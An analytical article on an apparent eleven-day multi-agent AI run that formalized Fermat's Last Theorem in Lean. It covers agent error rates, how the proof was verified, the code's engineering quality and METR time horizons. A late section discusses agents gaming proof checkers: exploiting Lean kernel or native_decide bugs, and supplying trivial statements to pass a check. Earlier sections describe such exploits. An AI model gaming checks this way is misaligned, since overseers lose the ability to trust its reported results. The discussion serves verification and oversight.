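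The agents had good reason to trust a card's status, because it changes only when the platform accepts a proof. An agent can't mark its own work as finished just because it believes it is. On an ordinary shared task list, a task is "done" when somebody says it is. If agents kept such a list for work that no program could check, it would contain their mistakes along with their results, and other agents would build on both.

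### How much credit the platform deserves

DAPLab concludes from the run that agents' environments matter as much as their models. The before-and-after comparison supports giving the platform a good deal of credit, but Anthropic doesn't say which model the failed attempts used, how many agents took part or how long they worked. If the successful run also had a better model or a larger budget, that would explain some of the improvement.

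Chen and colleagues have the same problem with their own measurements. They report on four projects that contributors completed on Prove2Me between mid-June and the end of July 2026. In the largest, six agents took thirteen days to formalize a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for making repeated choices under uncertainty. The agents produced 151,000 lines of Lean using two consumer subscriptions priced at $400 in total. Meta's $100,000 formalization of a combinatorics textbook came to 130,000 lines. Chen and colleagues count 30,000 agents for that project, more than twice the number Buzzard gave in his talk.

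The enormous apparent difference in cost is hard to interpret because a flat subscription fee is a poor measure of how much computing the agents used, and the books differ in difficulty. The Prove2Me agents also ran on newer models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figures can't separate the effect of better models from that of a better harness. That would require keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness, which they leave to future work.

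Nobody has run such a test for Fermat's Last Theorem either, which would mean giving the August model the same budget and starting files but no Prove2Me. Martin reports that the November run replaced the platform with general tools (a shared database and the version-control system Git), but that run also used a newer model. It shows that agents can manage without Prove2Me, though they still had a shared record outside the models.

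The model and the harness together produced the result of the eleven-day run. An agent working on a card needed the statement, the cards it might build on and some idea of how the proof should go. The platform stored the other 29,000 theorems, so the agent did not need to remember them. Replacing an agent with a fresh copy halfway through the run would have lost its unfinished reasoning and anything missing from its notes, but none of the accepted proofs.

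This makes the run weak evidence that a model can keep a huge project in mind for eleven days, but much stronger evidence that it can repeatedly do useful work from a reliable record. A test of the same model working alone, with only its own notes, could easily underestimate what it can do in a well-organized team. A company that gave the model a long project without such a record might see it fail much as the first attempts did.

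## How often were the agents wrong, and what caught the errors?

The excerpts Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning contain about ten mistakes in mathematics or code and several poor estimates of how long a step would take. Lean caught one of the mistakes. Agents noticed most of the others, in their own work or another agent's, usually before any further work was built on them.

### What Lean can and cannot catch

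Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step and any code it can't interpret. On the evening of Day 9, for example, a file failed with the error "Ambiguous term" on several lines. The agent worked out that Mathlib uses the name Gamma for both a function of complex numbers and a family of matrix groups, and decided to write the longer name. Mistakes like this take little effort to fix, because Lean reports where the problem is and no other agent has to help.

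Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a nonsensical short proof of the theorem appear to have been checked in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Such bugs are a good reason to run a finished proof through a second checker, but they are rare compared with the mistakes people and agents make when writing statements.

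Lean doesn't check whether a statement is the one its author meant. In the example of the seven cards, an agent wrongly claimed that every whole number above 2 has an odd prime factor. If it had left out the word "prime", the statement would have been true but useless, because every whole number has the odd factor 1. Lean would have accepted a one-line proof, and the platform would have marked the card as proved.

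AI systems that write their own formal statements often state the wrong theorem. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that turns written proofs into Lean. On 509 hard problems, it produced 205 correct formalizations and another 173 files that compiled but stated the wrong theorem. Nearly half of the files that passed Lean's check were wrong in a way that Lean couldn't detect. That system relies on a small specialized model, so the August agents may have done much better. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to their source.

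*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) gives an example of a subtle error in a rule for proving that something holds for every x. The rule is sound only if x is arbitrary, but the first Lean version omitted that condition and one other. Without the requirement that x be arbitrary, one could infer "every number is even" from "this number is even". Lean accepted the definition because even an unsound rule can be validly defined. Experts on the project spent about six person-months on review and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

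A project can also look nearly finished when it isn't. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2026) describes how agents under human supervision formalized a hundred-page proof in quantum complexity theory. At one point the code contained only one "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, but 114 of the 283 target statements and definitions were still unsettled. In some cases an agent had failed to construct an object and had assumed that it existed. The resulting theorem compiled, but anyone who used it still had to supply the object. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten before it fell to zero.

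The August run was less exposed to this problem because only its one-line goal, which a person wrote, had to mean the right thing. In a formalized textbook, every theorem is part of the product, so each misstatement is a defect. The August run's intermediate statements just had to be provable and lead to the goal, so an odd or overly narrow lemma did no harm if the proof that used it still worked.

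The way the agents divided the work also helped, because an accepted proof-sketch shows that the cards it relies on are strong enough before anyone tries to prove them. The card about odd factors would fail here, because no valid proof-sketch for the goal could use it. The remaining danger is that a card is too strong and therefore false. This may be why the agents' reviews focused on whether a statement was true as written, and why every faulty statement in the excerpts is false.

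### Errors that other agents caught

At 2:48 am on Day 3, an agent was planning a proof about modular functions, which have expansions as infinite series. It had claimed that the coefficients of each function in a certain family have bounded denominators. Another agent objected, and the first agent worked out an example and found the denominators p, p², p³ and so on, growing without limit. It gave up its planned proof but noted that the statement might still be true.

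Lean would eventually have rejected that proof because the claim was false. The objection saved the agent the time it would have spent trying to prove it.

Anthropic reports that the agents also caught several false statements early by reviewing one another's statements. In the Day 9 repair, the agents found the error at 10:10 am and had proved the whole branch by 12:54 pm. In an agent's note on the finished branch, two statements are labeled "ed.3" and "v6". Because every correction needs a new card, the agents had probably written three versions of one statement and six of the other. If so, rewriting statements was a normal part of the work.

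Reviewers made mistakes too. On the morning of Day 11, a reviewing agent told the team that it had approved a false lemma about what it called "model domination". Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about in general terms. No agent had yet started a proof that used the lemma.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the agents finished proving the final theorem, an agent objected to a different lemma that had passed review. The reviewer rechecked its argument and found that it had wrongly assumed that two maps into a space whose points can be added together must be equal if they become equal after multiplication by a number r.

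A 12-hour clock shows why this fails. Doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock, because the two times differ by six hours and twice six hours is a full turn. In the same way, two of the lemma's maps could differ by a point that becomes zero when multiplied by r. The reviewer also found that it had overlooked a missing assumption, that certain maps respect addition. It wrote that it had to post a correction promptly.

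An agent had made nearly the same mistake less than three hours earlier, at 5:51 pm, while writing a statement of its own. It noticed that it was canceling on the wrong side, reordered the calculation and found that the statement was true after all. The repetition matters because all the agents ran on the same model, and two copies of a model are more likely to miss the same error than two people with different training and habits. A second review by a copy is therefore worth less than one by an independent reviewer.

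Still, a second copy of the model caught both false lemmas on Day 11. An agent looking for a counterexample reasons differently from one checking whether an argument sounds right, even if both are the same model. In the morning's case, one agent computed an example while the other argued about it. This suggests that a team could get more from its reviewers by telling them to test examples, as one agent did on Day 2 when it checked points of order 19 by hand.

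### Errors that an agent caught in its own reasoning

In several excerpts, an agent makes a mistake and corrects it within a few lines. On Day 8, one needed the class number of a certain algebra, which is the number of essentially different versions of a structure inside it. The agent remembered this number as 1. In a standard formula, each version contributes one over a particular whole number, and the contributions add up to 5/12. A single version can't contribute 5/12, because 5/12 isn't one over a whole number. The agent noticed the mismatch, tried again, misremembered a related count, and finally recalled that there are two versions, which fits the formula because 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

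The agent had considered trusting a colleague who had said, correctly, that the answer was 2. Its memory was unreliable on this question, but it knew enough related facts to notice when they conflicted.

Less than an hour later, an agent's calculation contradicted a result in Ribet's 1990 paper. The agent assumed the mistake was its own, recomputed, and found a step it had missed. That is usually the right assumption when a calculation contradicts a well-known theorem. The agent caught this error because it had a published result to compare with, which an agent working on a new problem would often lack.

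An agent can also doubt a claim that is correct. On Day 3, one agent wrote that a statement was false in general, then wondered whether it could justify this and nearly softened the wording. It first looked for a counterexample and found one, so it kept the original claim, which was more informative to the other agents than a softened version would have been.

These excerpts cover reasoning that other agents may not have seen. If they are typical, many errors appeared only in the reasoning of the agent that made them, so counting only the errors that reached another agent or the platform would make the agents look more accurate than they were.

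### Estimates of time

The agents were much worse at predicting how long their work would take. The excerpts include five estimates that we can compare with what happened.

| Work | Estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of Mazur's part, as of the morning of Day 5 | One to three weeks | Finished at 9:40 pm that day |
| The same work, as of 3:30 pm on Day 5 | Days to about a week | Finished about six hours later |
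| Ribet's level lowering, as of Day 4 | Months | Finished on Day 11 |
| A step in the Langlands–Tunnell part, as of noon on Day 10 | Weeks | Finished in 2 hours 16 minutes |
| Building the whole proof as one project, as of the night of Day 11 | About a week | Done on Day 13 |

All five estimates were too long. If "weeks" means at least two, the estimate for the Langlands–Tunnell step was about 150 times too long. The revised estimate for Mazur's part was still at least eight times too long, even though most of that day's work was already done when the estimate was revised.

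The agents may have been estimating how long the work would take one worker, when dozens of agents could do it much faster. That could explain the estimates for Mazur and Ribet, but not the one for the step on Day 10, which one agent finished with a proof it wrote itself. Or the agents may have learned how long formalization takes from text written by people, for whom these estimates would have been reasonable or even optimistic.

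Agents also underestimated difficulty. One had rated the Day 4 lemma at a few days' work although it depended on Ribet's theorem. Another agent noticed the dependency but overestimated how long it would take, since the team finished Ribet's theorem within a week. On Day 10, a statement turned out to be a serious piece of analysis with no existing results to build on, so an agent replaced it with an algebraic version instead of spending the night on it.

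An agent that can complete a long task can't necessarily estimate how long it will take. Lean can't check forecasts, and neither review nor the dependency graph corrected the wrong ones in time to be useful. These errors did little damage because the run continued regardless. But a manager who relied on the plan on the morning of Day 5 might have canceled the project or moved agents away from a part that was hours from completion.

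The agents were far more careful when they described what they had finished. Nineteen minutes after the last statement closed, one called the result a momentous claim and decided to check it again before reporting it. The agent that answered the question in the team's chat said the result still awaited an independent recheck, and an update listed what that recheck would cover.

This restraint is good evidence that the agents could tell a platform status from a fully checked theorem, even when exaggeration was most tempting. It's weaker evidence of their general honesty, because the harness may have told them to report this way and the platform gave them an exact status to report. They had nothing comparable to consult when making predictions.

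### Why a checker changes the arithmetic

Even a low error rate would ruin a proof with 29,511 theorems unless something caught the errors. Suppose each theorem is right with probability 0.999, errors are independent, and nobody checks anything. The probability that all the theorems are right would be 0.999²⁹⁵¹¹, or about 1.5 in 10 trillion, and on average about 30 would be wrong.

An accuracy of 0.999 is already high. Agents could reach it if they were right 99% of the time and reviewers fixed nine out of ten of their errors. To have even a 50% chance of getting every theorem right, they would need an error rate of at most about one in 43,000 theorems.

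Now suppose that a perfect checker examines each attempt, that an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and that each attempt has an independent 0.3 probability of success. The chance that k attempts at one theorem all fail is 0.7ᵏ, so the chance of proving all 29,511 theorems within k attempts each is (1 − 0.7ᵏ)²⁹⁵¹¹. This reaches 99% when k is 42.

Most theorems would need far fewer than 42 attempts. The average is between three and four, for a total of about 98,000. About 830 theorems would remain unproved after ten attempts each, and about 24 after twenty. If the success rate fell from 30% to 10%, the limit would rise from 42 attempts to 142 and the average to ten. The work would cost about three times as much, but the finished proof would be just as reliable.

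An agent's error rate determines whether its result can be trusted, unless a checker tests the work, in which case the error rate mostly affects how much work is needed. The August run produced a reliable result from steps that could fail. Its success shows that the agents were right often enough to finish within the budget, not that individual agents were highly accurate. As Martin describes, the November run also relied on a grader that checked each proof the agents submitted.

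The number of output tokens gives a rough idea of how often the agents must have succeeded. At 30 tokens a line, writing an average proof of 360 lines once takes about 11,000 tokens, and the agents used about 200,000 per theorem. They could therefore have written at most about 18 complete drafts per theorem, even if they had used no tokens for reasoning or messages. They could have submitted more often by editing an existing draft, but they can't have been guessing blindly.

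However, real attempts aren't independent. If a theorem needs an idea that the model doesn't have, the 42nd attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. The agents could often avoid this by splitting the theorem into easier ones.

A false statement can't be proved, however many times the agents try. If they had posted one false card for every hundred true ones and tried each false one 42 times, they would have added about 12,000 failed attempts to the 98,000. That increase is tolerable, but a false card that blocked an important branch could waste much more time than the average suggests. Review was useful because it found false cards before the agents had worked on them for long. It didn't have to find them all, since the kernel would never have accepted a proof of the ones it missed.

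Human mathematics manages without a perfect checker. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) notes that referees often don't verify every proof in detail and that gaps can usually be filled in. A proof with 30 wrong lemmas might therefore be repairable, as Wiles's was, but somebody would first have to find the 30 among 29,511, and one gap in Wiles's proof took a year to repair. Most work outside mathematics has neither Lean nor referees who will spend months on it. Anthropic also warns that small quirks in individual agents could compound when many of them work together.

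### What an error rate would require

None of this gives the agents' error rate. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and it was probably more likely to pick dramatic mistakes and neat recoveries than routine mistakes. An agent that never noticed its mistake would also have had no reaction to record. The selection could therefore make the agents look better or worse than they were. Anthropic says it has not independently verified the mathematical claims in the excerpts, so they may contain a few more unnoticed errors.

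Other projects have published more useful records. For the combinatorics textbook, Gloeckle and colleagues classified the outcomes of nearly 30,000 agent runs. In 3,490 of them, the agent's changes were merged into the project. In another 589, reviewers approved the changes but a technical problem prevented the merge. In 976, the agent used up its ten rounds of revision without satisfying both the reviewers and the automatic checks. That is about one in five of these 5,055 runs. Restarts cut off another 6,120 runs, which reflects the software more than the agents' mathematics.

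The same project shows why a simple tally of outcomes can mislead. Its agents wrote two definitions of a complicated operation on tables of numbers, and both were wrong. Other agents proved lemmas that happened to hold for the wrong definitions. When a lemma was false, they recorded a counterexample and moved on without fixing the definition that had caused the trouble. A tally would count the proofs as successes and the counterexamples as failures, although the counterexamples had revealed the real problem.

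Lu and colleagues classified 21,651 review comments and reports, of which 55% concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper. They also ran their final automatic check for hidden assumptions on older versions of the code. It flagged 63 statements and definitions in the version from 6 May and none in versions from 11 May onward. Running a later check on earlier work reveals errors that nobody noticed at the time. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), a formalization directed by people, the agents had to log every dead end, including counterexamples to false claims.

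Much of the equivalent information for the August run should exist on Prove2Me, which keeps statements permanently. A useful count would include how many statements the agents posted, how many of those they later disproved or replaced as false, and how many proofs were rejected for each one accepted, with naming clashes and timeouts separated from mathematical errors. For each false statement, it would also include whether a reviewer had approved it, what exposed it, and how much work other agents had done on it by then.

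Such a count would still miss errors that nobody found, such as a false card that the agents abandoned because it seemed too hard. We can estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers separately check the same statements. The first finds 40 false ones, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 60% of the first one's 40. If its 30 are also 60% of all the false statements, there are 50 in total. The two lists cover 46 of them, so both reviewers missed about four.

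This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Copies of one model probably overlook some of the same errors, which would make the estimate too low. A better test would be to plant known false statements among the real ones and count how many the reviewers approve. The test could include the kind of cancellation that went wrong twice on Day 11, to see whether a second copy usually catches what the first missed.

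## Is the finished proof correct and usable?

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, no computer had yet checked the proof as a whole. Anthropic and Buzzard have since checked it in several ways, and very little doubt remains that it is correct. However, the code is poorly suited for other people to use.

### From 29,511 separate checks to one

Prove2Me checks each card separately, with "sorry" in place of its children's proofs, and thousands of separate checks don't guarantee a complete proof. The cards might depend on one another in a loop, or an agent might have used an extra axiom. The same text can also mean different things in different files, as with the name Gamma, so the theorem in a proof file could differ slightly from the one on its card. A bug in the platform could also have marked an open card as proved.

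The team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform the next morning. An agent had posted the plan for this recheck the night before. The plan was to check that each proof's theorem matched its card and that the proof assumed only Lean's standard axioms and the card's declared children. It also included checks that the graph had no loops and that every chain of dependencies ended in a card that needed no others.

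A day later the team built everything as a single Lean project, with the real proofs in place of the placeholders, so that Lean could trace the final theorem back to its axioms. Anthropic set the build to fail if it found a "sorry" anywhere, or if the theorem rested on anything other than Lean's three standard axioms, which Mathlib also relies on. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third is used to treat related objects as equal. If the agents had assumed Ribet's theorem instead of proving it, for example, it would have appeared as a fourth axiom and the build would have failed.

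### Checking the statement

A successful build can still prove the wrong theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers a, b and c, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. The version the agents proved requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

The theorem's statement is short enough for anyone who knows Lean to check by eye. By contrast, the statement in Axiom Math's recent formalization of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

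Someone who reads only the statement could still be misled, because a file somewhere in the 13 million lines could change what a symbol such as the power sign means. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which helps develop Lean, has a tool called comparator that checks for this. A person first writes a trusted file containing the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. According to the documentation in Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds that file and the submitted proof in sandboxes and confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both. It then rejects any axiom not on an approved list and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

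Anthropic's trusted file imported only Mathlib, and the proof passed Comparator's check. That check relies on the kernel being correct, so the team also ran nanoda, a separate version of the kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. The team sped nanoda up with small published patches that don't change its logical rules. Nanoda accepted every declaration.

Buzzard then did his own check. He put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the code and ran comparator successfully on it. Although the check used Anthropic's hardware, Buzzard judged the result himself, and he is a specialist who had publicly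 doubted, four months before Claude's run, that anyone would finish the formalization by 2029.

### Two kinds of bug in Lean

On 9 September, five days after the announcement, Trail of Bits, a security company, published the short false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. It exploits a function that extracts part of a string of text, whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. When the function extracts one byte from a short string, starting at an enormously large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. The false proof uses both answers to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one. This is a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

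The problem affects all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in 4.34.0-rc1. It is not in the kernel. The false proof uses the command `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom, so anyone who lists the theorem's axioms in Lean sees four instead of three.

An independent kernel such as nanoda would not catch this by itself, because a kernel checks what follows from the axioms, and the theorem does follow from this false one. Comparing the proof's axioms with the list of permitted ones does catch it. Claude's proof was written for Lean 4.30 and later moved to 4.33. Both versions have the bug, but the proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it could not have relied on the bug.

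Bugs in the kernel are more worrying because they may not leave an extra axiom behind. On 25 July, two weeks before the run, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed.

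This bug could get past comparator, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). Version 4.33.0, released while the Claude agents were working and relying on the kernel, fixed several more kernel bugs. At least one of those could also get past comparator if nanoda was not used.

There are good reasons to think that none of this affected the Fermat proof. The move to 4.33 brought in the fixes, and an exploit would probably have needed a different flaw in nanoda at the same point. Only a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel could reach the Collatz bug, and such a program should stand out among ordinary mathematics. The Next Web reports that Buzzard asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found roughly 100 lines, and when Buzzard inspected them himself, they only defined a convenience tactic. The agent could have missed a line,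 but Buzzard thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude completed the proof with a hack.

Checking has become stronger since then. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean 4.35 can recheck a project with four additional kernels. One of them comes with a formal proof that it is consistent, assuming that ordinary set theory is. Claude wrote that kernel and its proof under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Mathematicians have also begun to treat the Fermat result as settled. For example, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists it with the four-color theorem as an example of a formalized theorem.

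### Does this mean Wiles's papers are correct?

The checks establish that Fermat's Last Theorem is true and that Claude's proof is valid, but not that every argument in the published papers is valid, because an agent can silently repair or replace a faulty step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) emphasize this limit of translating proofs into Lean with AI in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. Even if they're right, the formal theorem can still be correct.

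*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Justin Asher, 2026) looked for such differences in the Fermat proof. Asher selected parts of papers, one AI agent compared each part with the Lean code, and a second agent challenged the first one's findings. The formal proof followed the broad classical strategy, but many intermediate results were narrower than in the papers or used different definitions.

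The definition of a modular elliptic curve is a good example. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define it geometrically, for instance by a map from a modular curve onto the elliptic curve. The agents' definition requires only a modular form whose coefficients match the numbers obtained by counting the elliptic curve's points modulo each prime. Mathematicians know that these definitions agree, but Asher did not find a formal proof of this in the code. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only the matching numbers, so the agents could leave the geometry out.

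None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error, in the papers or in Lean. Buzzard's impression is that the code faithfully follows the early literature. This gives some reassurance about the papers, but it rests on a comparison by AI agents and one expert's reading, and is much weaker than the evidence for the theorem itself.

### The code as engineering

About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the Imperial project's code and explain what might keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude's answer was fairly harsh. Sebastian Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's main developers, measured the structure of the proof's code the day after its release. The table combines their figures.

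| | August proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 60,474 | 8,312 |
| Median length of a file | 63 lines | 186 lines |
| Files over Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines | More than 900 | 2 |
| Exceptions to the usual computation limits | In about 11,700 files | On 5 lines |

Prove2Me stores every statement separately from its proof, so nearly half of the files contain only a statement and the typical file is short. But some proofs are very long. The 7,300-line proof from Day 10 is almost five times Mathlib's normal limit for a whole file.

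The project's high computation limits are a sign of fragile code. Lean stops working on a proof that takes too many steps, which is a cue for the author to find a more efficient argument. The agents' project sets its limit at 20 times Lean's default, and thousands of files override that. Some go up to 2,000 times the default, and others have no limit. This helps explain why a clean build takes nearly six hours on 96 cores.

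Almost a third of the code, measured in bytes, is generated text at the top of files. Lean's automated tactics draw on a large pool of lemmas, and adding a lemma to the pool can break a proof that used to work. The generated text switches off parts of the pool so that each proof runs with roughly the same lemmas available as when an agent wrote it. This was a sensible way to let dozens of agents work at once, but the proofs were never made to work together as a library's proofs must.

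The copied lines, about a fifth of the total, make the proof harder to maintain. If a new version of Lean breaks the lemma that appears in more than 300 files, somebody may have to repair every copy, whereas a single shared copy would need only one repair.

Keeping the proof working with new versions of Lean can take a lot of work. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repair. Some of the repairs were probably needed because Lean 4.33 has a stricter rule for deciding when two expressions match, which can stop tactics from applying a lemma (Lean, 2026). If a person spent ten minutes on each file, the repairs would take about 950 hours, or six months of full-time work. The upgrade was finished within about two weeks of the run, so agents presumably did most of it.

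The proof remains valid even if nobody upgrades it again, since anyone can recheck it with the old version of Lean. But a mathematician who wants to combine it with new material from Mathlib needs both to run on the same version of Lean. Lean had reached 4.35 by mid-October, so an unmaintained copy would already be out of date.

### Why Mathlib would not accept it

Mathlib's rules require explanatory notes on all definitions and major theorems, but the published proof has no comments. The code would also fail many of the library's automatic checks, such as those on line length and file headers. Agents could probably fix most of these problems if asked.

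Making the theorems general would be harder. The library is meant to contain each theorem once, in a form that suits as many later uses as possible. The agents' restricted versions of Mazur's, Ribet's and the other major theorems don't meet that standard, and the project's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalization of the general classical theorem. The code also defines "modular" and "semistable" as properties of a particular equation for a curve, although one curve can have many equations. Someone studying a different problem would often find that the theorem with the right name doesn't apply.

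Even a much cleaner version would need people to review it. According to The Next Web, Mathlib has around 3,000 open submissions and does not currently accept reviews by AI. Its reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-generated code because most of it has been poor. A reviewer who read 1,000 lines every working day would need more than forty years for this proof, even without the boilerplate. Contributors also have to understand everything an AI wrote for them, and probably no one understands all of this proof.

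Claude suggested that people could instead write new versions of the most useful parts for Mathlib, such as modular curves and their Jacobians, which it lacked, using the agents' files as a reference. This seems realistic, because a mathematician who already has a working definition and thousands of theorems that test it has a considerable head start, even if none of the code is reused.

### Buzzard's two-sided verdict

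Buzzard thinks the formalization tells mathematicians essentially nothing new, but he was enthusiastic about what it shows. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* quotes him as calling AI formalizations "robust enough to be built upon" because the proof has many layers.

Unlike the agents in earlier projects, the August agents had to write difficult definitions, prove theorems about them, and use those theorems in further proofs. A mistaken definition usually causes problems in the later proofs. If the agents had defined Jacobians badly, for example, they would probably have failed to prove the theorems of Mazur and Ribet that depend on them. The agents finished the proof, which is strong evidence that most of the early work was sound.

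Still, the agents tested each definition only as far as their own proof required. If a definition is wrong in a case that never arises in the proof, the final theorem will still be correct, but the next user may run into the mistake. Buzzard's judgment is therefore best supported for work inside a single project with a trusted goal. Anyone else who builds on the code should first check the definitions they intend to use.

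In October, Buzzard and six other experts argued for a slower approach to formalization. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), they welcome large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The August proof illustrates why they might worry. If every major theorem arrived as millions of lines with its own definitions, mathematicians would struggle to use any two of them together, even if each was correct.

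### What agents do when the goal is to pass a check

The finished proof is excellent where Lean checked it and often poor elsewhere. The agents were not responsible for all of the faults. Anthropic removed the comments before release, and the separation between cards encouraged copying. The special cases were a reasonable choice for agents whose only goal was one theorem. But the proof from the November run is shorter, so at least some of the bulk was avoidable.

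The August code shows that quality in one respect need not carry over to others. People who can write a correct proof of this size usually also care about making it clear and easy to maintain, but a manager can't safely assume the same of an agent whose long piece of work passes its tests. Some of these qualities would be easy to add to the check, for example by rejecting copied lemmas or very slow proofs. It is much harder to test automatically whether a definition is the right one for mathematicians who will need it in ten years.

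A more serious possibility is that agents could pass a check without doing the work. In an example from Comparator's documentation, a solver has to supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and prove the equivalence. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. This shortcut wasn't available for Fermat's Last Theorem, because a person had written the statement to be proved and Mathlib already defined everything in it.

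*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that agents could also exploit a bug in the checker, and that training might reward this habit. Even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. Suppose that agents make 98,000 attempts and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of slipping a false proof past the checker. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99999⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%, and one false card could invalidate everything that depends on it.

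Nobody has found a sign that the August agents tried anything like this. But the Collatz disproof shows that AI-assisted work can already produce an invalid proof that the kernel accepts because of a bug. Lean's official guidance recommends using comparator together with external checkers in high-risk cases, including those involving unaligned AI. The Fermat proof had both kinds of check, and teams should plan for the same before they give agents weeks of unsupervised work.

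## How does the run compare with measured time horizons?

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's highest figure in November 2026 was 27 hours, while formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would probably take one person decades. The August run may show that the measurements are far too low, but that depends on what METR measures.

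### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in March 2025. They timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project when they start a task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew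 the code might need much less time.

An agent then attempts each task several times. METR now uses six runs per task, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight for earlier tests. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success. Fitting the formula to the model's results gives h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β, so a larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

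Suppose a model attempts four tasks, 20 times each, with these results:

| Human time | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 90% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 14 | 70% | 68% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 30% | 32% |
| 64 hours | 2 | 10% | 9% |

The best fit has h = 8 hours and β of about 0.76, so the model's 50% time horizon is 8 hours, even though no task was exactly that long. The results are symmetric around 8 hours because 4 and 16 hours are each one doubling away from it, and 1 and 64 hours are each three doublings away. The model's 80% time horizon, read from the same curve, is about 2 hours 15 minutes. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons.

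A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

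### The figures in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

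METR needed the new tasks because its older ones had become too easy. It had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The problem was already visible in March, when Cotra (2026) discussed METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this much too conservative. The November figure is close to the January forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

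The human times are uncertain too. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others. Long tasks are hard to time, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

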